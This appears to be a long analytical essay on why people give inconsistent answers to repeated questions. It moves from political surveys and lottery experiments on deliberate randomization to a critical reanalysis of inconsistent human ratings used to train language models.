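In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued that public opinion had looked unstable because researchers relied on single questions. When they averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, the averages were much more stable from one interview to the next than the individual answers. Averaging more questions increased the stability until it approached that of party loyalty, which Converse had found to be far more stable than any policy opinion. In slides on the method, Ansolabehere lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents as sources of error that weaken correlations.

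If each question measures the same attitude with reliability R and independent errors, the average of k questions has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a single question has a reliability of 0.45, the average of ten such questions has a reliability of 4.5/5.05, or 0.89, so attitudes that look erratic when measured with one question would look almost fixed when measured with ten.

This is strong evidence against the view that political opinions are mostly random, but weaker evidence against Converse's division of people into two groups. Suppose 45% of people give consistently left-wing or right-wing answers to all ten questions, and the other 55% toss a coin for each. The coin-tossers' averages stay near the middle in every interview and the others' stay at the extremes, so the averages from two interviews again correlate at 0.89. To test for this, researchers could look only at people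 with averages near the middle. Small differences between these people should persist from one interview to the next if they have real but moderate attitudes, and disappear if they are tossing coins.

The theory of conflicting considerations also predicts stable averages. Someone who knows more left-wing than right-wing reasons will give more left-wing answers overall, even if each answer depends on what they happen to think of. But a stable average does not mean that a person has a stable opinion on every policy that went into it. A government can't tell whether people favour public housing from their general position on the economy.

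### Asking again within minutes

Panels are hard to interpret because people may change their minds during the long gaps between interviews. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, avoided this problem by repeating a question within the same survey. In most of their experiments, people chose between two options that differed in several features, then answered a few similar questions before seeing the original again. In an earlier study with a similar design, none of the 9,472 participants mentioned having seen a question twice.

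Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again within minutes. If everyone were equally inconsistent, this would mean a response stability of about 87%, close to that of the kidney volunteers on controversial pairs over two weeks. Real changes of mind can hardly explain so many reversals in so short a time.

Jenke and King also tested whether better wording makes answers more consistent. They took four questions from a major election survey and compared the original versions with improved ones that, for example, added missing labels or separated two combined issues. People changed their answers slightly more often on two of the improved questions and slightly less often on the other two, but none of the differences was clear. Jenke and King point out that most improvements remove bias, and because bias affects both answers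 in the same way, removing it does not make them more consistent. Asking the same question before both repetitions did not reduce the changes either. That counts against the idea that the preceding question determines which considerations people think of, though chance could still do so.

They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in people, and they look for its causes in how people think and pay attention. Like Achen, they think people have real preferences, but they attribute the error to the person instead of the question. However, their typical question requires people to weigh several features at once, so the four tests of wording on ordinary questions are better evidence about Achen's explanation than the overall figure of 23%.

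### Settling for an acceptable answer

People can also have an opinion but not make the effort to recall it or work it out. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. Someone who satisfices may pick the first acceptable answer, agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, or give every item the same rating. Krosnick expected people to satisfice more when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it, and when they don't care much about the survey.

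Satisficing can produce consistent answers. A person who agrees with every statement will agree again next month and appear to hold a stable opinion. Researchers can detect this by including a statement and its opposite. Someone who agrees that the government should leave housing to private business, and also agrees that it should not, probably isn't expressing a view about housing.

Offering "don't know" as an answer can reduce non-attitudes, but it doesn't eliminate unstable answers. Without that option, some people will give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. George Bishop and colleagues reported in 1980 that about a third of the people they interviewed took a position on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. The 1980 panel questions about Russia and government services both ended with "or haven't you thought about this?", and half of the answers still changed. People were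 also inconsistent about whether they had an opinion. In January, 9% were unsure about Russia and 17% about services, but only about four in ten of them were unsure again in June.

"Don't know" can also let people with real opinions avoid working them out. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues reported that people were most likely to choose it when they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or were near the end of it. Offering the option also didn't make the remaining answers more consistent over time, as it should have if it mainly removed people without opinions. Researchers can instead ask everyone for an answer and then ask how sure they are of it, which keeps weak opinions in the data and marks them as weak.

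## Whether varying choices are errors, deliberate or imprecise

People who are unsure of an answer may also vary it on purpose, which economists call deliberate randomization. Suppose a volunteer wants patient A to have a good chance of getting the kidney and patient B to have some chance. If the volunteer chooses A eight times and B twice, those answers may express exactly what the volunteer wants and contain no error.

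Most tests of this idea use lotteries. Researchers can offer the same choice between lotteries many times, describe the options in a few numbers, and pay participants for one answer selected at random, so a careless answer can cost money. But participants can win only a few dollars, and only for themselves, so few of them can care much about which of two similar lotteries they get. The experiments can show what makes repeated choices vary, but their findings on how often choices vary may not apply to moral questions.

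### Asking three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students choose between two lotteries in each of ten pairs. A four-sided die decided what each lottery paid. In one pair, the first lottery paid $0.50 on two faces and $4.50 on the other two, and the second paid $1.60, $2.25, $2.25 or $2.80. The researchers called this pair "hard" because neither lottery is clearly better. They also included easy pairs, and pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, so nobody had a reason to choose the worse one.

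The students first answered each question three times, with other questions in between and no warning. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after the instructions had told them about the repetition. In the first part, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. In the second part, 71% still did, almost always on hard pairs, and 33% to 48% of students varied their answers on any single hard pair.

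Forgetting or a change of mood can hardly explain different answers given seconds apart. On hard pairs in the second part, students took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each later one, about as long as it took to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva think that students made a plan the first time and then carried it out. In a questionnaire, 79% of the students who had varied their answers in this part said they had done so deliberately, and 12% said they had changed their minds. About 70% of those who said they had varied their answers deliberately mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk.

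Only one answer counted for payment, so a student who picked A twice and B once had a two-thirds chance of playing A and a one-third chance of playing B. Under expected utility theory, such a mixture can never be better than both lotteries. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, the mixture is worth 9.33. But a mixture can be better than both for someone who scores each option from two points of view and goes by the lower score. If A scores 10 from the first and 4 from the second, and B scores 4 and 10, each lottery's lower score is 4, but an even mixture scores 7 from both. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a similar theory, in which people have several attitudes to risk and value a lottery by the one that makes it look worst.

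People may also randomize to avoid regret. If they split their answers between two lotteries and the one they don't get turns out to pay more, they can blame the draw instead of themselves.

Some of the hedging may have been a misunderstanding, though. One student hoped to "increase my chances of getting more tokens", but only one answer counted for payment, so varying the answers could not spread the risk. This student varied the answers deliberately but might still take them back after thinking about the rules. Misunderstanding seems less likely in a follow-up at the California Institute of Technology, where 26 students answered a single hard question three times for prizes ten times as large, and half of them varied their answers.

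Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that telling people about the repetition may also suggest that the experimenter expects them to vary their answers. They add that the later answers may have been quick only because students had become familiar with the lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data would also fit a random utility model in which a new error occurs each time a question is asked, even when it is repeated immediately.

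### Hard questions or small gaps

In random utility models such as logit and probit, people reverse their choices more often when the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva reported that differences in expected utility predicted little once they accounted for which questions were hard. They concluded that something other than closeness in value makes people vary their answers.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and argue that the label "hard" had hidden the effect of how close the two lotteries were in value. The lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most 36 cents in hard pairs and at least 75 cents in easy pairs. The hard pairs came from a pilot study in which people had answered them slowly and split about evenly between the two options, as people do when they are close to indifferent. The label therefore already contained most of the information about the gap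 in value, so a regression that includes both cannot separate their effects.

They then ran their own experiment with 103 students in Zurich. It included the seven pairs from the announced repetitions and 30 new pairs, most of them between easy and hard. Students answered each question four times, with other questions in between. The researchers used 20 further choices to estimate each student's attitude to risk, and from that the gaps in value. On average, students were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. Across the 37 pairs, average consistency and the average estimated gap had a correlation of 0.71.

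The link was much weaker for individual students, with the estimated gap in value explaining only about 5% of the variation in how consistently a particular student answered a particular question. Some of this weakness is inevitable, because four answers measure consistency only roughly, and 20 choices give only a rough estimate of someone's attitude to risk. But for the seven original pairs, adding labels for hard and dominated pairs raised the share of variation explained from 8% to 25%. The labels may capture the true gap better than the estimates do, or people may find some choices hard for reasons other than closeness in value.

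The dominated pair is an exception to the pattern. Students chose between 103 tokens for certain and 98 tokens for certain. The gap was as small as in the hard pairs, but only 4 of the 103 students ever answered inconsistently. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that this result contradicts models that add an error to the value of each option. It fits models in which a person's attitude to risk varies instead, because no attitude to risk makes a certain 98 tokens better than a certain 103.

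### Offering a mixture directly

If students vary their answers to get a mixture of two lotteries, they should choose the same mixture when offered it directly. In the second part of the Zurich experiment, students chose one of five urns for each pair of lotteries. Each urn held four balls, and each ball stood for one of the two lotteries. An urn with three balls for A and one for B gives the same chances as answering A three times out of four. The table compares the urns students chose with their earlier answers, counting each student's record on each pair separately.

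| | Same answer all four times | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an urn with one lottery | 2,514 | 352 |
| Chose an urn with a mixture | 581 | 364 |

In about half of the records with varied answers, the student did not choose a mixture when one was available. In 61% of the cases where students did choose a mixture, they had earlier given the same answer all four times. The proportions in the mixture matched the student's earlier answers only 15% of the time.

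An exact match is a strict test, because somebody who answers at random with the right probabilities will often miss the intended proportions by chance. But students who did this would have matched their urns about 40% of the time, and would have given four identical answers only about 25% of the time, so the looser version of the theory doesn't fit either. This is strong evidence that inconsistent answers to unannounced repetitions are mostly not attempts to get a mixture. It is weaker evidence about announced repetitions, in which people can plan their answers.

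Students chose mixtures more often when the two lotteries were close in estimated value. Near-indifference could therefore lead students both to choose mixtures and to choose inconsistently, even if the wish for a mixture does not cause the inconsistency. A person who hardly cares which lottery they get loses little by leaving it to chance, and may be glad to stop thinking about it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 225 people, who could choose one of two lotteries or let a free coin flip decide. In half the questions, a "tax" halved every prize, which should bring the lotteries closer in value. People chose the coin flip 5.5% of the time with the tax and 4.7% without it. But under the tax, they chose it more often on easy pairs (8.7%) than on hard ones (6.2%), although the easy pairs still had the larger gaps in value. Some people may have flipped the coin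 because the smaller prizes were not worth thinking about.

Another 221 people could choose a coin flip that cost nothing, 10, 30 or 50 pence. They chose the free flip 11.9% of the time and a paid one 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid. When there was no coin, the same people gave inconsistent answers in 32% of their records. In this experiment, how close the options were in value did not clearly predict whether people chose the coin, and people who varied their answers more were not clearly more likely to choose it.

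Afterwards, 90% of these participants said they had noticed the repeated questions. Of those, 84% said they had tried to be consistent. Some may have said so because it sounded respectable, but if most were telling the truth, much of the inconsistency was unintentional. Among the 31 who had not tried, 10 described hedging and 12 described something like changing their minds.

### Meeting one's own mixture again

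People who choose a mixture because they like it should choose it again. In an experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026), participants used a slider to mix two lotteries. Later, they used a slider to choose between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries. Suppose somebody mixed 70% A with 30% B. If they preferred this mixture to both lotteries, they should put all the weight on it in the second choice. If the 70% expressed a noisy preference for A, they should lean towards A again when A is the alternative.

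About half of the answers in the first part were mixtures. When participants saw these mixtures again, they put all or nearly all the weight on their own mixture in 15% of cases, fewer than the 18% expected if they had moved the slider at random. In 76% of cases, their answers fit a noisy preference for one of the lotteries.

The 76% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 69% of answers would have fit by chance. An even split counts as a fit whatever the person does next, and it was the most common mixture. Without the even splits, roughly 65% of answers fit, compared with roughly 55% expected by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a taste for mixtures than for any particular theory of noise.

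Adeney also cites a 2024 study by John Rehbeck and a co-author in which people could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance to the smaller sum. Nobody wants less money, so participants apparently use such tools to mix options even when they have no reason to.

### Tracking the mouse

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, reran the experiment with announced repetitions on 49 students at the University of Southern California and recorded their mouse movements. The main finding held up. When repetitions were far apart, 84% of students varied at least one answer, and when they were in a row and announced, 65% did. But on hard questions, students who varied their answers in one part were not clearly more likely to do so in the other. We would expect a link if the same deliberate habit explained both, although 49 students may be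 too few to detect it. When repetitions were far apart, 24% were also inconsistent on a pair with a dominated lottery, and hedging cannot justify that inconsistency.

The cursor started at the bottom of the screen, and the two lotteries were in the top corners. A path that curves towards one lottery before ending at the other suggests the student was torn between them. When repetitions were far apart, the paths curved about as much every time. When repetitions were announced, the paths curved on the first answer and were much straighter on the next two, as if students were carrying out a decision they had already made.

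Adamo and Coricelli argue that most students also varied their answers deliberately when repetitions were far apart. Except for those who chose inconsistently on dominated pairs, students moved the mouse about as directly when they departed from their first answer as when they repeated it. Adamo and Coricelli take this as evidence against noise, because they expect noise to cause more hesitation on changed answers. But a student who values two lotteries almost equally should hesitate about as much before choosing either one, even if random error decides the choice. In the announced part, students' mouse paths were more curved when they switched, which is surprising if they were following a plan. A comparison of a simple random-error model with a coin-flipping model was inconclusive.

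### What deliberate randomization can still explain

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review the field in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. They present deliberate randomization as a cause of varying choices in addition to changing preferences and mistakes, and some of their evidence is hard to explain as noise.

One study asked people to make the same choice 20 times, with only one answer counting. In one version, people learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted, and stopped when it was. They then varied their answers much less on questions with a dominated option, which suggests that confusion about the rules had caused some of the variation. On the other questions, their answers varied about as much as before. Early results from another study suggest that people who like randomizing over gains dislike it over losses. Near-indifference alone would not produce that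 difference, because two losses can be as close in value as two gains.

Outside the laboratory, students applying to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, only one of which, chosen at random, would count. Of these students, 14% submitted contradictory rankings although they had no strategic reason to. Some may have wanted to randomize, but clerical errors could produce the same contradictions.

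Deliberate randomization therefore probably explains some of the variation when people know a question will come up again, but little when they don't. It is unlikely to be the main cause in the kidney studies, where the researchers shuffled the features to disguise the repeated pairs.

### Preferences without an exact balance point

In another experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomize between a certain payment and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, people wanted to randomize for every certain payment between $5.30 and $12. Somebody who values the gamble at $8 should choose the gamble over $6 and choose $11 over the gamble. A person who wants to randomize at both amounts cannot be indifferent both times, because $11 is better than $6. They may strictly prefer a mixture to either option, or their preference may be imprecise, with no exact price for the gamble.

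Decision theorists call a preference incomplete when a person prefers neither option but does not consider them equally good. To tell this from indifference, a researcher can improve one option slightly. Suppose the kidney volunteer cannot decide between patients A and B, and the researcher adds a month to the time B has waited. An indifferent volunteer should now choose B. If the volunteer still cannot decide, the preference is probably incomplete.

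Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) measured imprecision by asking people how sure they were about their choices between lotteries. Such studies find wide ranges in which people are unsure. But people lose nothing by saying they are unsure, so two people with equally firm preferences may report them differently. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) instead used choices that had consequences. Participants chose between a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, and an even gamble between the two. About half chose the gamble. People who cannot compare the two bets might choose it, but so might people who like to hedge.

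How often people avoid choosing depends heavily on the alternative researchers offer. Adeney let people skip a question and receive a random mixture, and they skipped only 9% of questions in the slider version. In a 2020 study by Yudistira Permana, people chose "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, although this also gave them a random draw. Yet in a 2018 study by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues, 53% of participants accepted a free coin flip. The first two figures are shares of choices and the third is a share of people, but together they suggest that people are more willing to flip a coin than to admit they cannot decide.

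On the imprecision account, answers vary because the person's preference between the options is itself imprecise, though a passing thought or the position of the options on the screen may decide each answer. A person could also pick the option on the left whenever their preferences don't settle the comparison, and their answers would be consistent if the options never switched sides. We therefore cannot predict from imprecision alone how often answers will vary.

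### Noisy perception of amounts

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) place the noise at an earlier stage. In their theory, people perceive sums of money imprecisely, much as they perceive brightness or length. The noise is in the computation, since even people who know exactly how they feel about money and risk combine slightly wrong amounts.

If the errors are proportional to the amounts, the ratio between two sums matters more than the difference. Suppose a person's impression of each sum is typically off by 10%. They would then recognise that $22 is more than $20 about 75% of the time, and do equally well with $220 and $200. Multiplying every prize by the same number would test this. If noisy perception causes the reversals, they should stay about as common, whereas a logit model with constant errors predicts fewer reversals when the prizes get larger. The experiment with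 the halved prizes came close to this test but measured coin flips, so it would need to be rerun with repeated choices.

The choice between 103 and 98 tokens is a problem for a simple version of the theory. With errors of 10%, people would choose the larger sum only about 64% of the time, but almost all of them chose it every time. They read the digits when that is enough to choose. Noisy perception is more plausible when people have to combine several amounts and probabilities into an overall impression. A researcher could check this by displaying each lottery's average payoff. If reversals became much rarer, the noise was probably in the computation, although some people might just start choosing the higher average.

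### Knowing that one is unsure

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) studied cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's awareness that their decision may not be the best one for them. In their experiments, people valued lotteries and then said how certain they were about those valuations. The less certain they were, the less their valuations varied with the probabilities. They tended to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, as if they had started from a middling answer and stayed close to it.

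This account also attributes the noise to the computation, but it predicts a bias towards the middle as well as random variation. When Enke and Graeber made some problems more complex, people's answers became less sensitive to the probabilities. This is better evidence for the account than the correlation with stated certainty, because a preference about the outcomes should not change when the outcomes and their chances stay the same. The evidence is not conclusive, because a person who dislikes complicated lotteries could prefer the simpler version.

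People's reports of how certain they are can also contain errors. Someone may report doubt because they calculated badly, barely care, or are modest. Asking again after giving people more time or a calculator could help to distinguish these reasons. Doubts about the calculation should shrink, but people may remain unsure about a comparison they have never settled.

### Choices with a right answer

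Sean Duffy and John Smith (2025) paid participants to pick the longer of two lines, a task in which researchers know the right answer. Participants all had the same preference, yet they still made errors, especially when the lines were nearly equal.

Random error in perception or in the response can therefore produce the pattern found in lottery choices without any change in preferences. But it may not be the cause there, because imprecise preferences would also lead to more reversals near a tie. One clear advantage of the line experiments is that researchers can measure the gap with a ruler instead of estimating it from people's choices.

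People may vary their choices deliberately even when there is a right answer. Suppose a person has to guess the colour of each of many cards, 70% of which are red. Always guessing red is correct 70% of the time. Many people instead deliberately vary their guesses, choosing red about 70% of the time. This is a mistake, because it makes them correct only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

### Leaving a moral choice to chance

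A few experiments have tested deliberate randomization when other people's interests are at stake. In a follow-up by Agranov and Ortoleva, 57 students chose between two ways of dividing money among three people. One gave everybody $13. The other gave the student $17, a second person $27 and a third $1. The students knew they would answer three times in a row, and 42% varied their answers. For the lotteries with large prizes, 50% varied their answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

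In an experiment described in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, people could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give another person €5, or flip a coin to decide between the two. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when people chose between money and a mug for themselves. People may choose the coin because it lets them be partly generous or gives the other person a fair chance. Lottery experiments may therefore understate how often people want to randomize moral choices.

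The kidney studies did not offer volunteers a coin flip between the patients, so they cannot show how many would have wanted one. Researchers could add the urns from the Zurich experiment and ask volunteers to set each patient's chance of getting the kidney. A volunteer who chooses patient A eight times out of ten and then gives A an 80% chance may want both patients to have a chance. If the volunteer gives A a 100% chance, the two choices of patient B were probably errors or passing changes of mind. Mistakes in reporting a choice are unlikely to explain much of the variation, because volunteers rarely changed a choice when asked to confirm it.

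## Ratings collected to train language models

Developers of language models collect far more answers than the kidney or lottery experiments did, but they rarely ask a rater the same question twice. Contradictory ratings therefore go into the training data without anyone noticing. The harm this does depends on whether the contradictions are random.

### From ratings to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare or score several replies to the same prompt. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores replies to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

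Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry form of the logit model, with errors of the same size for every rater and every reply. If the errors are random, they do limited harm. Suppose raters would choose reply A over reply B 95% of the time, but decide by coin toss a fifth of the time. They then choose A 86% of the time, and the estimated gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82 error units, but A is still clearly ahead. If raters instead favour longer replies regardless of quality, the reward model learns to favour length too.

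When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a vote of three to two then counts as much as a vote of five to nothing.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, such as when a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference and answers that depend on wording or order.

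### Two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two existing datasets. One comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people chatted with language models about topics of their choice. After their first message, they rated up to four replies from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. They continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two replies from it at each later turn.

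In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these prompts from a larger pool, for which a language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They chose mostly borderline prompts, with at most two versions of any request.

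In each dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of noise. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other pairs, the person may have preferred one reply. A robustness check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but gives a very different rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The paper does not explain the difference. If the 43,933 pairs include different replies to the same prompt, which people rated side by side, many of the "inconsistencies"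 are ordinary preferences.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. In one of those four, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. Across the four pairs, about 106 answers rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The paper's appendix classes these answers as consistent, yet they are counted among the 240 inconsistent ones. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of answers differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

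Even in these three pairs, the two prompts are not identical. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but one mentioned increasing its power output. The average rating was 80 for one and 65 for the other. Random error would not move the average, so either the wording influenced people or many of them saw a real difference. The ratings of two prompts about finding weaknesses in software look more like noise, because the averages were 48 and 49 even though 22% of raters scored the prompts more than 30 points apart.

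The 15-point threshold also makes small errors count as inconsistency. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of just over 8 points, two ratings of the same reply will differ by 15 or more about 20% of the time. Such ratings would still have a high reliability, 0.9, if the replies' true scores had a standard deviation of 25. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a stricter threshold of two standard deviations of each person's own score differences. Together with a looser definition of similar prompts, this lowered the PluriHarms rate from 37% to 15%.

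### Forty-four repeated cases

To find cases in which nothing had changed, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, reply and model. This left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They coded each case by the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether the reply could be judged in conflicting ways, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then used these codes, but no fixed rule, to sort the cases into four groups.

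| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

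The classification depends heavily on what the researchers thought of the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They cite the strong link between content and group as evidence that the groups are meaningful, but they had used the content to assign the groups. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

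The paper does not report how many identical replies received scores less than 15 points apart, so we can't tell whether the 44 cases are most of the repetitions or a small minority.

Some of the 44 may not be repetitions over time. Several published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for investment advice, which a person is unlikely to type twice word for word. At such points, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model, and these could be identical. Four of the nine published examples, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. Participants couldn't see the numbers, so they would rarely have hit 50 on purpose. If the slider started in the middle, some may never have moved it.

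*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer measure of noise. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned and talked to four models at once without knowing which was which, then both rated and ranked the four conversations. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and agreed on the order of any two models roughly 78% of the time. The models were fairly close in quality, so near ties probably explain some of the disagreement.

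The same people were much more consistent about their general preferences. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited the text when they had the chance.

### Why consistent raters saw more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters judged content less harmful. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

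inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio of 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with the lower average ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

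However, prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm at 10 and a request for methods at 90 will have a higher ratio than someone who rates every mention of self-harm at 90. A high ratio may therefore come from careful distinctions between prompts.

Strict raters may also look consistent because they have no room to vary near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose two raters see the same differences between ten prompts and never make an error, but one rates each prompt 40 points higher than a typical person and the other 40 points lower, as far as the scale allows.

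| Rater | Five prompts on a serious theme | Five other prompts | Ratio for the serious theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scores | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | |
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.06 |
| Lenient | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.74 |

The lenient rater seems far less consistent on the serious theme, although neither rater is noisy. On a theme of mostly harmless prompts, the other rater would seem less consistent, so the effect on a person's average depends on the mix of themes. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a test that rules out this effect, such as repeating the analysis without ratings near the ends of the scale.

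### Filtering noise or filtering a view

To see whether inconsistency would affect training, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's verdict, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". According to the main text, leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives different numbers, with verdicts flipping for 17 prompts when the draws came only from the more consistent half of raters and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

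Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them, unless the simulation covered fewer prompts. According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Even dropping raters at random would flip some verdicts. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority for the opposite verdict about a quarter of the time. Borderline prompts like this are common in PluriHarms, and the paper does not compare its filter with dropping raters at random.

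Some evidence suggests that lenient ratings reflect a view. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, but a person's other ratings were more informative. When GPT-4.1 was given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted their ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning how high a person generally rates, but random error in a person's ratings would not help predict their ratings of new prompts.

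Noise can look like leniency, though. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which seems lenient if careful raters average more. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate some prompts again, since lenient raters with a settled view would give low ratings both times and people answering at random would not.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic or psychological trait that clearly predicted inconsistency. So filtering would probably not exclude a particular demographic group, but it could still exclude many of the people who see less harm in borderline requests.

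### Comparing the remedies

Developers can repeat questions, estimate how reliable each rater is, model people's preferences as a distribution, or ask better questions. These remedies make different assumptions and miss different problems.

| Remedy | Assumes one correct answer per comparison? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating questions | No | A mistake that the rater makes every time |
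| Estimating each rater's reliability | Yes | A minority with a consistent view of its own |
| Modelling a distribution of preferences | No | Answers from people with no preference |
| Asking better questions | No | Slips and passing moods |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but that is only enough to identify very inconsistent raters. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 items.

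They also suggest letting raters say they are unsure, asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and asking whether a greeting is acceptable rather than how good it is. They report no measured gains from either set of changes. In the survey experiments by Jenke and King, better wording did not clearly make answers more consistent, but it might still make them more valid.

In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan and two co-authors proposed a distributional reward model, which represents a range of preferences instead of reducing them to one score. Developers can also adapt a model to each person, as in GPT-4.1's predictions for PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues object that both approaches assume there are preferences to model. If a person has rated greetings at random, a model adapted to that person may fit the random ratings as if they reflected the person's taste.

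Kirk and colleagues compared four models, including an ordinary version of Meta's open model Llama, a version trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and a version that also adapted to each participant's own ratings. Participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one, and the personal version 5.8 points higher. The extra 1.5 points suggest that individual ratings carry some personal signal. The gain may be small because people mostly want the same things, or because each person had given only about 46 ratings on average, too few to average out the noise.

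### Whether cleaner ratings change the model

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a trained model. Huang and colleagues tested a related idea with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. The method starts with a rough guess at the correct answer to each comparison and estimates how often each rater gives that answer. It then re-estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. They drop comparisons that end in ties and give the others more weight when reliable raters agree.

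They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference". They say this isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation counts any departure from that preference as an error. If three of five raters always prefer cautious medical advice and two always prefer frank advice, the two in the minority would get low reliability scores even though they never contradict themselves.

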